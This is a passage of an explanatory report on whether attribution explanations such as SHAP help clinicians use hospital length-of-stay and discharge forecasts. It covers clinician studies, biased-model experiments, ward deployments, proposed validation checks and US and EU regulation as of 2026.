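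Clinicians may also find attributions too simple. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands and showed them a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change to the inputs that would change the prediction) and a set of weighted rules. They conclude that the simplicity of importance scores, which developers often praise, may make the scores hard to believe. Some clinicians also worried about taking responsibility for a decision even when they trusted the model.

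The need for an explanation depends on the decision. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. A paediatric nurse thought a forecast of when a patient would move to another bed needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with other lung diseases. Rahman concludes that explanations are often unnecessary for bed allocation and other basic decisions.

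This is unusually direct evidence about the kind of decision that length-of-stay forecasts support. It applies to bed managers, who mainly need accurate totals. Discharge planners have more use for the reason for a forecast, since a patient waiting for a care home needs different help from one still on a ventilator.

### When two explanations conflict

Rahman studied how clinicians respond when attribution methods disagree by showing them two patient cases from a model that predicts early-warning alerts up to eight hours ahead. Each case came with two lists of three contributing factors, produced by different methods. In the first case, the vital sign that triggered the alert was at the top of one list and missing from the other. In the second, both lists included the vital sign that triggered the alert but ranked it differently.

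The conflict did not greatly concern the clinicians, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Twelve of the 14 described explanations as a prompt to review the patient, to be weighed against everything else they knew. One senior doctor said that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion. Six of the clinicians trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

Their tolerance makes sense when the alert is correct and the patient is in the next room. Two lists give the clinician more things to check, and the clinician can soon find out which of them matter by examining the patient. A 14-day forecast is harder to check because nobody will know for two weeks whether it was right.

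Conflicting explanations might also help clinicians notice a wrong prediction, but both of Rahman's scenarios used correct predictions. A clinician who sees two lists may believe the more familiar one. A neonatal specialist in the study said one method made more sense because it fitted what they already believed. Three clinicians thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one of the senior doctors said information out of context could make them less certain. Less certainty would be desirable only if the prediction were wrong.

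### Liking and understanding

Most studies with clinicians collect opinions, and many are very small. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one hospital rated SHAP explanations, with averages from 3.60 to 4.60 out of 5. According to the paper, these ratings should not be treated as evidence of clinical benefit. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI. Almost 60% of the articles contained no evaluation, and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation by experts in the field.

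A much larger survey compared three displays of SHAP values for a model that predicts whether an intensive care patient will soon need intubation. The displays were a force plot (showing which inputs raise or lower the predicted risk), a bar chart and a heatmap, all adapted to show changes over time. The 206 clinicians, who took part through the online platform Prolific, answered factual questions and rated the heatmap highest of the three for usefulness and fit with clinical work.

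That result can help a developer who has already decided to show SHAP values, but it concerns comprehension and opinion, not decisions about intubation. The display was also smaller than a length-of-stay network would need. The model used ten variables over seven hours, so an hourly heatmap has 70 cells, while a heatmap of a 24-hour TPC record needs 2,088, even without the decay indicators.

Clinicians can like a chart before they understand it. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP explanations and praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Several could not interpret the axis labels and units at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but a short explanation resolved the confusion. The staff also asked for normal ranges on the chart, which would help because a SHAP value compares the patient with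 a reference group that may be far from healthy.

Many clinicians also liked the explanations because they matched their experience. One approved of a chart because its top-ranked feature, the heart-strain blood marker NT-proBNP, was the one they would have guessed. Such a match shows only that the attribution is plausible.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinical workers in the United States, 78% of them nurses, to compare four explanations of a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes:

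- LIME highlighted the words that raised or lowered the predicted risk.
- Attention highlighted the 30% of words with the largest attention weights.
- Patient retrieval showed the three most similar patients who had the predicted outcome.
- GPT-4, a language model, wrote three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against it.

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights, which included words such as "of" and "with", had little relevance. Nobody gave the written reasons a negative rating on whether they were understandable or reasonable, and 18 participants agreed that they increased confidence.

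The order of preference is unrelated to how closely each explanation depends on the model. GPT-4 received the admission note and the predicted outcome, but nothing about how the model had used the note. If the model had predicted death because of an irrelevant word, GPT-4 could still have written three sound medical reasons for expecting death. The attention weights come from inside the model. They can be poor explanations, but an emphasis on "of" might be a sign that the model has learned something useless, which fluent reasons would conceal.

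Hou and Wang also checked beforehand that the examples contained no obviously wrong or irrelevant information. This was sensible for comparing formats, but it gave participants little chance to show whether they could spot a bad explanation.

### Trust and acceptance

More trust is an improvement only if clinicians trusted the model too little before. Rosenbacke, a researcher at Copenhagen Business School, describes the aim as enough trust for clinicians to use a model comfortably, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. Researchers cannot tell from a trust rating whether clinicians trust a model too little or too much unless they also know how accurate the model is.

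Explanations may matter less for trust than developers hope. Eleven of Rahman's 14 clinicians said their trust would depend on experience with the tool, including how often its predictions proved accurate. Rahman concludes that explanations help most when a tool is new or its user is inexperienced, and become less important after that. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* similarly found that clinical performance and users' initial attitudes mattered more for successful use than the explanation interface. However, its participants judged artificial patients, and some may have rushed through the questionnaire.

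Clinicians find it harder to build trust through experience in a tool that predicts length of stay than in one that predicts cardiac arrest within minutes, because they may not learn whether a forecast was right until several shifts later. The forecast can also change the outcome. If a tool predicts a stay of 14 days, and a planner arranges social care early so that the patient leaves after 8, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful.

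*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured acceptance in an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision about each imaginary patient, saw the tool's advice and decided again. The tool gave its result alone, with SHAP, or with a clinical explanation. Each format had six cases, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one format.

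Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP. Acceptance also correlated with ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability. A SHAP chart might show that a low blood count raised the recommended amount, but the surgeon has to supply the medical reason, which a clinical explanation includes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clinicians find medical reasons more persuasive than attributions.

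A higher acceptance rate does not show that patients would have received more appropriate amounts of blood, because persuasion is useful only when the advice is good. A medical reason can also be true of the patient without having affected the model's output. The clinical explanation may therefore have gained acceptance because it sounded like something a colleague would say, which is also how GPT-4's reasons gained confidence.

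### Decisions with a good model and a biased one

In the most informative experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately included bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

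Participants first assessed two patients without help, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more patients with the help of a model's predictions. For three of these patients the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

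| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' judgement far more than the standard model improved it. Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore found no clear protection, and explanations could prevent more than half of the harm or make it slightly worse. The standard model's benefit was 1.5 points larger with explanations, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the benefit measured with or without them.

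The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model relied on. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. To avoid being misled, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and then discount the prediction.

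Because the explanations covered images, the results apply to health-record models only by analogy. Attributions for a length-of-stay network are given for named variables, so a chart could show directly that an age over 80 added 6 days to the predicted stay. This should make some faults easier to find. But clinicians are more likely to notice a bias that looks medically absurd than one that seems plausible. Old age is a believable reason for a long stay, so a planner could read the chart correctly and see nothing wrong with it.

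Another experiment on images also found that most of the benefit came from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a heatmap from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method, raised it to 88.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the heatmap last, so some of this gain could have come from looking at the scan again. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

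Some experiments cannot detect the harm that Jabbour and colleagues found. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice. In such a test, anything that makes people more willing to accept advice also makes them more accurate, so a misleading explanation could improve accuracy as much as a faithful one if it was convincing. The paper acknowledges this limitation and recommends that later studies include different kinds of AI errors.

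### Attributions turned into prose

A developer could use a language model to turn a SHAP chart into a short paragraph. Clinicians would probably like this, given the preferences that Hou and Wang found. The clinicians who compared explanations for Yeo and colleagues also favoured text with clinical names. However, no randomised trial appears to have tested how prose based on attributions affects clinicians' decisions.

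The closest experiments use language models that explain a diagnosis directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned physicians to four groups for a set of radiology cases. A control group of 24 had no help. The other groups received a language model's advice as a standard answer (24 physicians), a list of possible diagnoses (30) or step-by-step reasoning (23). Comparing the standard-answer and step-by-step groups can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, which a comparison with the control group cannot do. With groups this small, the study can reliably detect only large differences.

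Written explanations can also be persuasive when they should not be. Digital Health Insights reports on an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnosed skin conditions from images. They received an AI prediction alone, with text from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. The results indicate that adding an explanation may sometimes do more harm than good.

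Describing attributions in text would add another risk, because ordinary sentences tend to express causes. Suppose SHAP attributes 3 days of a forecast to ventilator pressure. An accurate sentence would be that the forecast is 3 days longer with this patient's pressure than with typical values from the reference group, averaged over the ways of filling in the other inputs. A language model might instead write that respiratory failure is slowing the patient's recovery. This is easier to read and may be true, but the attribution does not support it. A clinician who sees only the text cannot tell which parts came from the attribution and which the language model added.

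Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) examined how sonographers respond to predictions and then to explanations. They describe the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as poorly understood. There is even less evidence for length of stay.

### Discharge forecasts on the ward

No published randomised trial appears to have compared hospital staff who saw length-of-stay or discharge forecasts with staff who did not. However, several hospitals have used such forecasts, and two have reported shorter stays afterwards.

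*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool used at the seven hospitals of Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut. Every morning, XGBoost models update estimates of each patient's chances of leaving within 24 and 48 hours and risks of death and intensive care. Green alerts mark patients who may soon be ready to leave, and red alerts mark those at risk. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use the tool, and the average stay fell by 0.67 days after its adoption.

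The Hartford tool does show explanations. A clinician who clicks on a prediction sees a waterfall plot, which starts at the average prediction and adds each variable's contribution until it reaches the patient's own. In one example, a patient's predicted risk of death was 23.8%, compared with an average of 7%. Age added 6 percentage points, a high fall-risk score added 5 and agitation added 2. Several requests for specialist advice in the past day also raised the prediction. The care team had made those requests, so this part of the explanation mostly reflected the team's own concern about the patient.

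The fall of 0.67 days reflects the combined effect of forecasts, alerts, explanations and staff training, so it does not show how much the waterfall plots contributed, or whether clinicians opened them often enough to matter. Dimitris Bertsimas, a co-author of the paper, and Hartford HealthCare also have a commercial interest. According to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), they created a company whose software is meant to improve length of stay and staffing.

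*Machine-learning-based hospital discharge predictions* (Levin, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) studied discharge forecasts on four units at Johns Hopkins. Staff could see each patient's prediction on the electronic board they used during discharge rounds. The study covered 120,780 predictions for 12,470 patients and compared the trend in length of stay before and after the forecasts were introduced.

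Stays fell by more than 12 hours on one general medicine unit and on the telemetry unit, which monitors patients' hearts. They did not change significantly on the surgical unit or on a second medicine unit. Levin and colleagues note that the units differed in how they used the forecasts. This suggests that a forecast shortens stays only if staff can act on it, for example by bringing forward a scan or a prescription.

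Their abstract mentions predictions on the board but no explanations, so the shorter stays are not evidence that attributions help. The design also cannot rule out that other changes at about the same time shortened stays on the two successful units. Levin founded the company that developed the technology, and he, several co-authors and the university own shares in it.

Staff can also use a forecast routinely without believing it. In *Assessing an Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Discharge Prediction Tool*, Dunn, Schmer and Truong observed rounds on two medical units at a large urban teaching hospital, where a tool flags patients who may be ready to leave within 48 hours. Case managers used it for 95.9% of 170 flagged patients, and the teams discussed discharge planning for 97.3%. But when clinicians commented on the tool's prediction, they agreed with it only 53% of the time.

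In interviews with 14 members of staff, Dunn and colleagues found that doubts about the tool's accuracy, low awareness of it and limited transparency about its algorithm held back adoption. An explanation might improve transparency. It could also confirm the doubts about accuracy, which would be useful if the clinicians who disagreed with the tool were right, but the agreement rate alone does not show whether they were.

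Researchers still publish new length-of-stay models with SHAP charts that nobody has tested on their intended readers. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat, acknowledges that it did not examine how clinicians understand or use its SHAP results, or whether the models affect decisions or outcomes.

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, has introduced a related tool that predicts which patients will need nursing care after they leave. One of its developers hopes to run a randomised trial in which only some staff see the prediction. This could show whether the prediction helps, but testing the explanation as well would require a third group that sees the same prediction with its attributions.

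## What is needed before clinicians can rely on these explanations?

No published trial appears to have tested whether attributions improve decisions about length of stay. Researchers also disagree about whether hospitals need to explain individual forecasts. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods cannot reliably explain a prediction for one patient. They want hospitals to rely instead on validation, thoroughly testing whether a model works for many different groups of patients. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues reply that hospitals need both explanations and validation.

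### The dispute over individual explanations

Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for describing a model's general behavior. They object to relying on explanations of single predictions, because a doctor usually has only intuition for judging whether such an explanation makes sense. Ghassemi warns in the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* that explanations could make decisions worse. Other critics add that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

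Cinà and colleagues answer that the problem of intuition mainly affects images. If a heatmap highlights a kidney on a scan, the heatmap doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so a clinician who sees that a model relied on body mass index and glucose can consider whether that is sensible. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because medicine does expect people to understand some complex tools, such as radiography machines, which only specialists may operate. They add that trials have weaknesses too, such as unrepresentative patients and results that soon go out of date.

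The point about named inputs is only partly convincing. A chart that attributes 3 days of a predicted stay to creatinine doesn't show whether the network responded to the level, a recent rise or the fact that somebody ordered the test. Clinicians still need intuition to judge whether 3 days is reasonable. Cinà and colleagues hope that clinicians who notice an odd reason for a prediction will report it and so reveal a fault that affects many patients. This could work when the reason is absurd, but clinicians probably wouldn't report a faulty reason that seemed believable.

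The two sides partly agree. Cinà and colleagues do not want explanations to replace trials, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor models. The remaining dispute is about whether to show clinicians an explanation for an individual patient. Experiments with clinicians so far favour Ghassemi's position, since explanations did not clearly protect them against a biased model, but those explanations were of X-rays.

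*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) argues that explanations can help to check whether a model is fair or robust but cannot guarantee that it is, and that they are most needed when a system has not yet been shown to work in practice. Length-of-stay networks are at that stage. By the same argument, a hospital with good evidence that its forecasts work has less need to explain them.

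### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using models that people can read directly instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation can never be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the original model and make it unnecessary. If a simple model matches a network's predictions 90% of the time, it is wrong about the network the other 10%, and the user doesn't know in which cases.

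This argument applies most directly to LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values correctly describe a narrow aspect of the network itself, not of an imitation, so their weakness is that the description is incomplete.

Rudin also points out that people often know things that aren't in the database. A discharge planner may know that a patient's daughter is coming to stay next week. With a readable model, the planner can see that it ignores support at home and adjust the forecast. Readable models also tend to use fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances for data-entry errors. If staff enter each item by hand with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of records with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with about 10% of records with ten items.

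Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, although many developers assume otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance much more.

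The table compares results from several studies of length of stay. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) turns a large set of decision trees into a few if-then rules. *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records* (2022) compares many kinds of model on two datasets. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* classifies stays as short or long. The table also includes three studies that appeared earlier. Higher values are better for every measure except the errors in days.

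| Study | Measure | Readable model | Less readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* | Share of variance explained | Ten rules: 0.31 | Boosted trees: 0.32 |
| Baniecki and colleagues | Patients ranked in the right order | Cox regression: 0.645 | Boosted trees: 0.668 |
| Xu, strokes caused by bleeding | Area under the curve | Logistic regression: 0.828 | Stacked ensemble: 0.843 |
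| NHSX | Root mean squared error (days) | Linear model: 6.60 | CatBoost: 6.26 |
| *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records* | Mean absolute error (days) | Decision tree: 5.07 and 4.11 | Recurrent network: 4.57 and 3.90 |
| *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* | Accuracy | Decision tree: 0.60 | Random forest: 0.88 |

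Most of the differences are small. The difference in Xu's study was not statistically significant, although a study of 1,970 patients could easily miss a real difference of that size. In the COVID-19 benchmark, the recurrent network's half-day lead on the first dataset is about as large as the spread in each model's results.

The paediatric study is the exception, and its decision tree was also erratic, with an accuracy of 0.60 and a spread of 0.15. A single tree did badly for NHSX too. Its error was 0.55 days on the training data but 9.11 days on new patients, worse than the 6.94 days from predicting the mean for everybody. The tree had memorised its training patients, and a tree that detailed can have thousands of branches, so it isn't readable either.

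The ten rules are the best evidence for Rudin's position. They come from 21,023 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, with 217 variables from the first 24 hours. The method trains 1,000 small trees, treats every branch as a possible rule, and searches for the few rules whose weighted sum best predicts length of stay. The result depends on this search, since two standard interpretable models did much worse: LASSO regression explained 19% of the variance and a single decision tree 21%. On 25 other datasets, ten rules typically lost about 10% of the explained variance.

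A clinician can apply the rules by hand, starting from the average stay in the training data. The table shows the four most important rules for an invented patient. The patient is on a ventilator in a general unit and has 12 diagnosis codes, 14 recorded breath volumes and a highest plateau pressure (a measure of pressure in the lungs) of 20.

| Rule | Days | Applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilated, at least 9 diagnosis codes and at least 10 recorded breath volumes | +2.93 | Yes |
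| Ventilated, not first admitted to the cardiac surgery unit, no mask ventilation | +2.35 | Yes |
| Ventilated, at least 17 diagnosis codes, no pressure support mode | +3.05 | No |
| Highest plateau pressure of 23.35 or less | −1.82 | Yes |

If none of the other six rules applies, the forecast is 3.46 days above the average. The rules are the model, so explaining a forecast requires no attribution method and no approximation.

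Anyone who reads the ten rules can also spot possible faults that, in a network like TPC, a developer would have to suspect and test for. Four of the rules use the number of diagnosis codes. Staff assign the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III for billing, after the patient has left. If the count comes from those codes, the model uses information that is not yet available after 24 hours, and its accuracy on the ward would be lower than the published figure. Another possible fault is that the top rule depends on how often staff recorded the patient's breath volume.

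None of these readable models updates its forecast every hour, and TPC gets most of its accuracy from trends over time. A hospital that needs hourly forecasts might therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a readable model than the table shows. Cinà and colleagues also recommend a simple model whenever possible, so it makes sense to build one first and adopt a network only if its extra accuracy would change decisions.

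### Checking the forecast

A hospital that chooses a neural network should check the accuracy of its forecasts before examining the attributions, since a faithful explanation of a bad forecast does not help anyone plan. Published accuracy is often poor. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021), which compares methods on detailed intensive care data, reports an error of 57 hours in predicting the remaining stay, more than twice the median length of stay.

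Accuracy can also vary between hospitals and decline over time. Rocheteau and colleagues, who trained TPC on eICU patients admitted to intensive care in 2014 and 2015, suggest testing models on newer data than the training data. Wei and colleagues did this in Oxfordshire by training on two years of admissions and evaluating on the third.

The forecast should also be calibrated, which means that patients with a forecast of 5 days should stay about 5 days on average. CatBoost, one of the Gloucestershire baselines, was poorly calibrated. About half of the patients it placed in the high-risk categories were very low risk, which NHSX defined as a stay of no more than 6 days. A planner who acted on those scores would have spent about half their effort on patients who would soon have left anyway.

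The hospital should test the network on its own admissions from after the training period. The network's error should be smaller than the error from always predicting the local median, and smaller than the error in the staff's own estimates. Average stays should match the forecasts within a margin that the hospital sets in advance, including for long stays and for every patient group large enough to assess. The hospital should repeat the test regularly, because passing once is only weak evidence of how the network will perform the following year.

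A network that is accurate on average can still be unreliable for some patients. Rocheteau and colleagues therefore made a heatmap of TPC's average percentage error on eICU, with time since admission on one axis and predicted remaining stay on the other. They chose these axes because staff know both values when the forecast appears, so a clinician can look up how reliable similar forecasts have been.

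The map shows that long forecasts were unreliable on the first day and improved quickly afterwards, which no attribution would reveal. For example, two patients could each have a forecast of 9 more days, one six hours after admission and the other on the third day. If ventilator pressure adds 4 days and creatinine adds 2 to a baseline forecast of 3 for both patients, their attribution charts are identical and may be equally faithful, but the first forecast is much less reliable. A neat chart could even make that forecast more persuasive.

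Rocheteau and colleagues suggest telling staff not to act on long first-day forecasts. That may be too cautious, because they also found that these forecasts were too short. A patient with a first-day forecast of 9 days is likely to need a bed for even longer, so a planner could reasonably start arranging social care without relying on the predicted discharge date.

The map does not show this because it gives the size of the errors but not their direction. Percentages also make forecasts that are too short look better than forecasts that are too long. A forecast of 9 days is wrong by 50% if the patient stays for 18 and by 200% if the patient stays for 3. A second map that shows whether forecasts tend to be too long or too short would fix both problems. Each hospital would have to draw its own maps, and could then display a range beside each forecast, such as how long the middle half of similar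 patients stayed.

### Checking the attributions

Once the forecast is good enough, the hospital needs to know what the attributions measure. Changing only the baseline can change the attribution to ventilation from 6 days to zero for the same patient, and a logarithmic output scale can turn attributions from days into multiplicative factors. The documentation should state the baseline, the output scale, the attribution method and its settings, and how the software fills in missing values. A second analyst given this documentation and one patient's record should be able to reproduce the attributions to within sampling error. The chart should mark any value that the software filled in.

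Next, the hospital should check whether the attributions describe the network it intends to use. It should run removal tests on that network, because Fan and colleagues found that a method such as DeepLIFT can do better than a random ranking on one network and worse on another.

An attribution method that does not beat random rankings should not be used at all, because this is a minimal test. To pass, the method should do better than nearly all of, say, 100 random rankings, with at least two rules for replacing the removed values, both among all patients and among long-stay patients alone.

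A more demanding control is a single ranking of the variables, used for every patient. If removing the top variables in this ranking changes the forecasts as much as removing the ones the method picked for each patient, the individual charts add little, and the hospital could use one list for the whole unit.

Third, clinicians need to know whether the attributions would stay the same after retraining. A hospital will retrain its network as practice changes, and the new network can rank the variables differently even if it is equally accurate. A clinician who saw creatinine at the top of a patient's attribution chart in March and urea in April might think the patient's condition had changed.

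A developer can test in advance whether attributions depend on a network's random starting values by training ten networks that differ only in those values and comparing their attributions for the same patients. One reasonable rule is to show a variable only if it keeps the same sign and stays among the top five in at least nine of the ten networks. If creatinine and urea change order from one network to another, the developer could add their attributions together and show the sum as one figure for kidney function. For many patients, only one or two variables may meet the rule, and the chart should then show only those.

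### Checking what staff do with them

A display can mislead staff even if every number on it is correct, because people easily mistake an attribution for a cause. Cinà and colleagues warn against this, since an explanation can reveal causes only if the model itself is causal. Rudin suggests replacing the word "explanation" with terms such as "summary of predictions" or "trend".

The wording on the screen should describe the forecast, not the patient's recovery. Treatments need particular care because staff can change them. The display could list them separately as signs of how ill the patient is.

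The hospital can test a display on the clinicians who will use it. They could read a chart and then say whether lowering the patient's creatinine would shorten the stay, with "the chart does not show this" as one of the options. The display passes if at least nine out of ten choose that option. The test takes an afternoon, and a failure does much less harm at this stage than after the display has reached the wards.

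The last check is a prospective study, which follows decisions as staff make them. Rocheteau and colleagues describe TPC as a proof of concept and say that such a study is necessary to show any real benefit. The study would need three groups: no forecast, the forecast alone, and the forecast with its attributions. Researchers should assign whole wards to these groups at random, because a doctor who has learned from the attributions may use that knowledge when treating patients in the other groups.

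Length of stay is a poor outcome for measuring what the attributions add. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ days between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the stays. In the Gloucestershire data $\sigma$ was about 6.9 days, even after NHSX had capped every stay at 30. A forecast that shortened stays by half a day would need about 3,000 patients per group. If the attributions shortened them by another tenth of a day, detecting that would take about 75,000 patients per group, and more still with whole wards in each group.

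Planners' decisions are easier to study, because researchers could record whether planners started work early on patients who later stayed long and whether they wasted effort on those who left quickly. Researchers should analyse correct and incorrect forecasts separately. Attributions pass this test if staff make better decisions overall with them than with the forecast alone, and are no more likely to follow incorrect forecasts.

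Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations can help developers reject a poor model before a trial begins. These checks are ordered with the same aim. Most of them need only stored data, and if one fails, developers can skip the later ones.

### Matching the evidence to the user

Not everyone needs all of this evidence.

| Check | Developer looking for faults | Bed manager | Discharge planner or bedside clinician |
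|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, calibrated forecast | Not required | For the total number of beds | For individual patients |
| Stated baseline, scale and missing data | Required | Only if the display includes attributions | Required |
| Better than a random ranking | Required | Only if the display includes attributions | Required |
| Stable after retraining | Not required | Only if the display includes attributions | Required |
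| No suggestion of causes | Covered by training | Only if the display includes attributions | Required |
| Prospective study | Not required | Of the forecast | Of the forecast and the attributions |

A developer can use attributions on a network that forecasts badly, because the purpose is to find out why. Stability doesn't matter much, since the developer is studying this particular network and not others like it. The developer can check a lead by changing the input and rerunning the network, and a false one wastes a few hours. Faithfulness matters most for this use, and plausibility hardly matters.

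A bed manager needs accurate totals, so the hospital should compare the predicted and actual numbers of occupied beds for several months. Attributions are optional for this purpose, as Rahman's interviews also suggested. If the predicted totals start to drift from the actual ones, the developer should use attributions to investigate, and need only tell the manager the conclusion.

Decisions about individual patients require the most evidence. A planner who delays a care home application because of a misleading chart may keep a patient in hospital for another week. A bedside clinician might even change a treatment, which an attribution never justifies. No length-of-stay network in the studies described here has passed all six checks for this use.

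### What the law requires in late 2026

The rules in the United States and the European Union do not prescribe any attribution method. They are also narrower than Fan and colleagues' claim that regulations require a justification for each automated clinical decision.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for the administrative support of a hospital. It also excludes decision support for health professionals that meets four conditions:

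- It does not analyse medical images, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026). For independent review, the FDA looks for a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing values. A SHAP chart could be part of this account but would not be enough alone, and it cannot make up for failing another condition. The FDA has treated repeated measurements from a monitor as a pattern, so a network that reads hourly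 heart rates might count as a device however well its developer explains it.

How a length-of-stay network is regulated depends on its intended use. A forecast that a hospital uses only to count beds fits most naturally under administrative support, in which case the test of independent review does not apply. If a company sold the same network for deciding who is well enough to leave intensive care, the FDA could reasonably see it as a medical device.

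Since January 2025, a separate US federal rule, HTI-1, has required certified electronic record systems to show users a list of facts about the predictive tools that their developers supply. The list includes each tool's intended use, inputs, tests of fairness and accuracy, and maintenance plans. The rule defines a predictive tool by how it works, not by how risky it is, so the definition appears to include a bed-planning forecast that comes with the record system. The duty falls on the developer of the record system, so a network that a hospital built itself is not covered in the same way. The list describes the tool as a whole and does not have to include an explanation for each patient.

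In December 2025, the federal health technology office proposed removing these requirements in a further rule, HTI-5. The proposal does not change the law until the office finalizes it, so a hospital should check its status before relying on a supplier to provide the list. The hospital can also ask for the same information in its contract.

The EU's AI Act places its main transparency duties on high-risk systems. Providers must supply instructions that describe a system's accuracy and limits and help users interpret its output. People who oversee the system must be able to understand those limits and avoid relying on it too much. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for certain listed uses and only when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This right does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

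These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A forecast used only to plan beds would probably not be high-risk, because bed planning is not a listed use and has no medical purpose that would make the software a medical device. Triage of emergency patients is a listed use, so the same forecast could become high-risk if a hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

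Cinà and colleagues think explanation methods are not yet mature enough for the law to require a particular one. They suggest that regulators allow any method but ask developers to justify their choice. For a length-of-stay network, that justification should include the results of the removal tests on the network the hospital will use.
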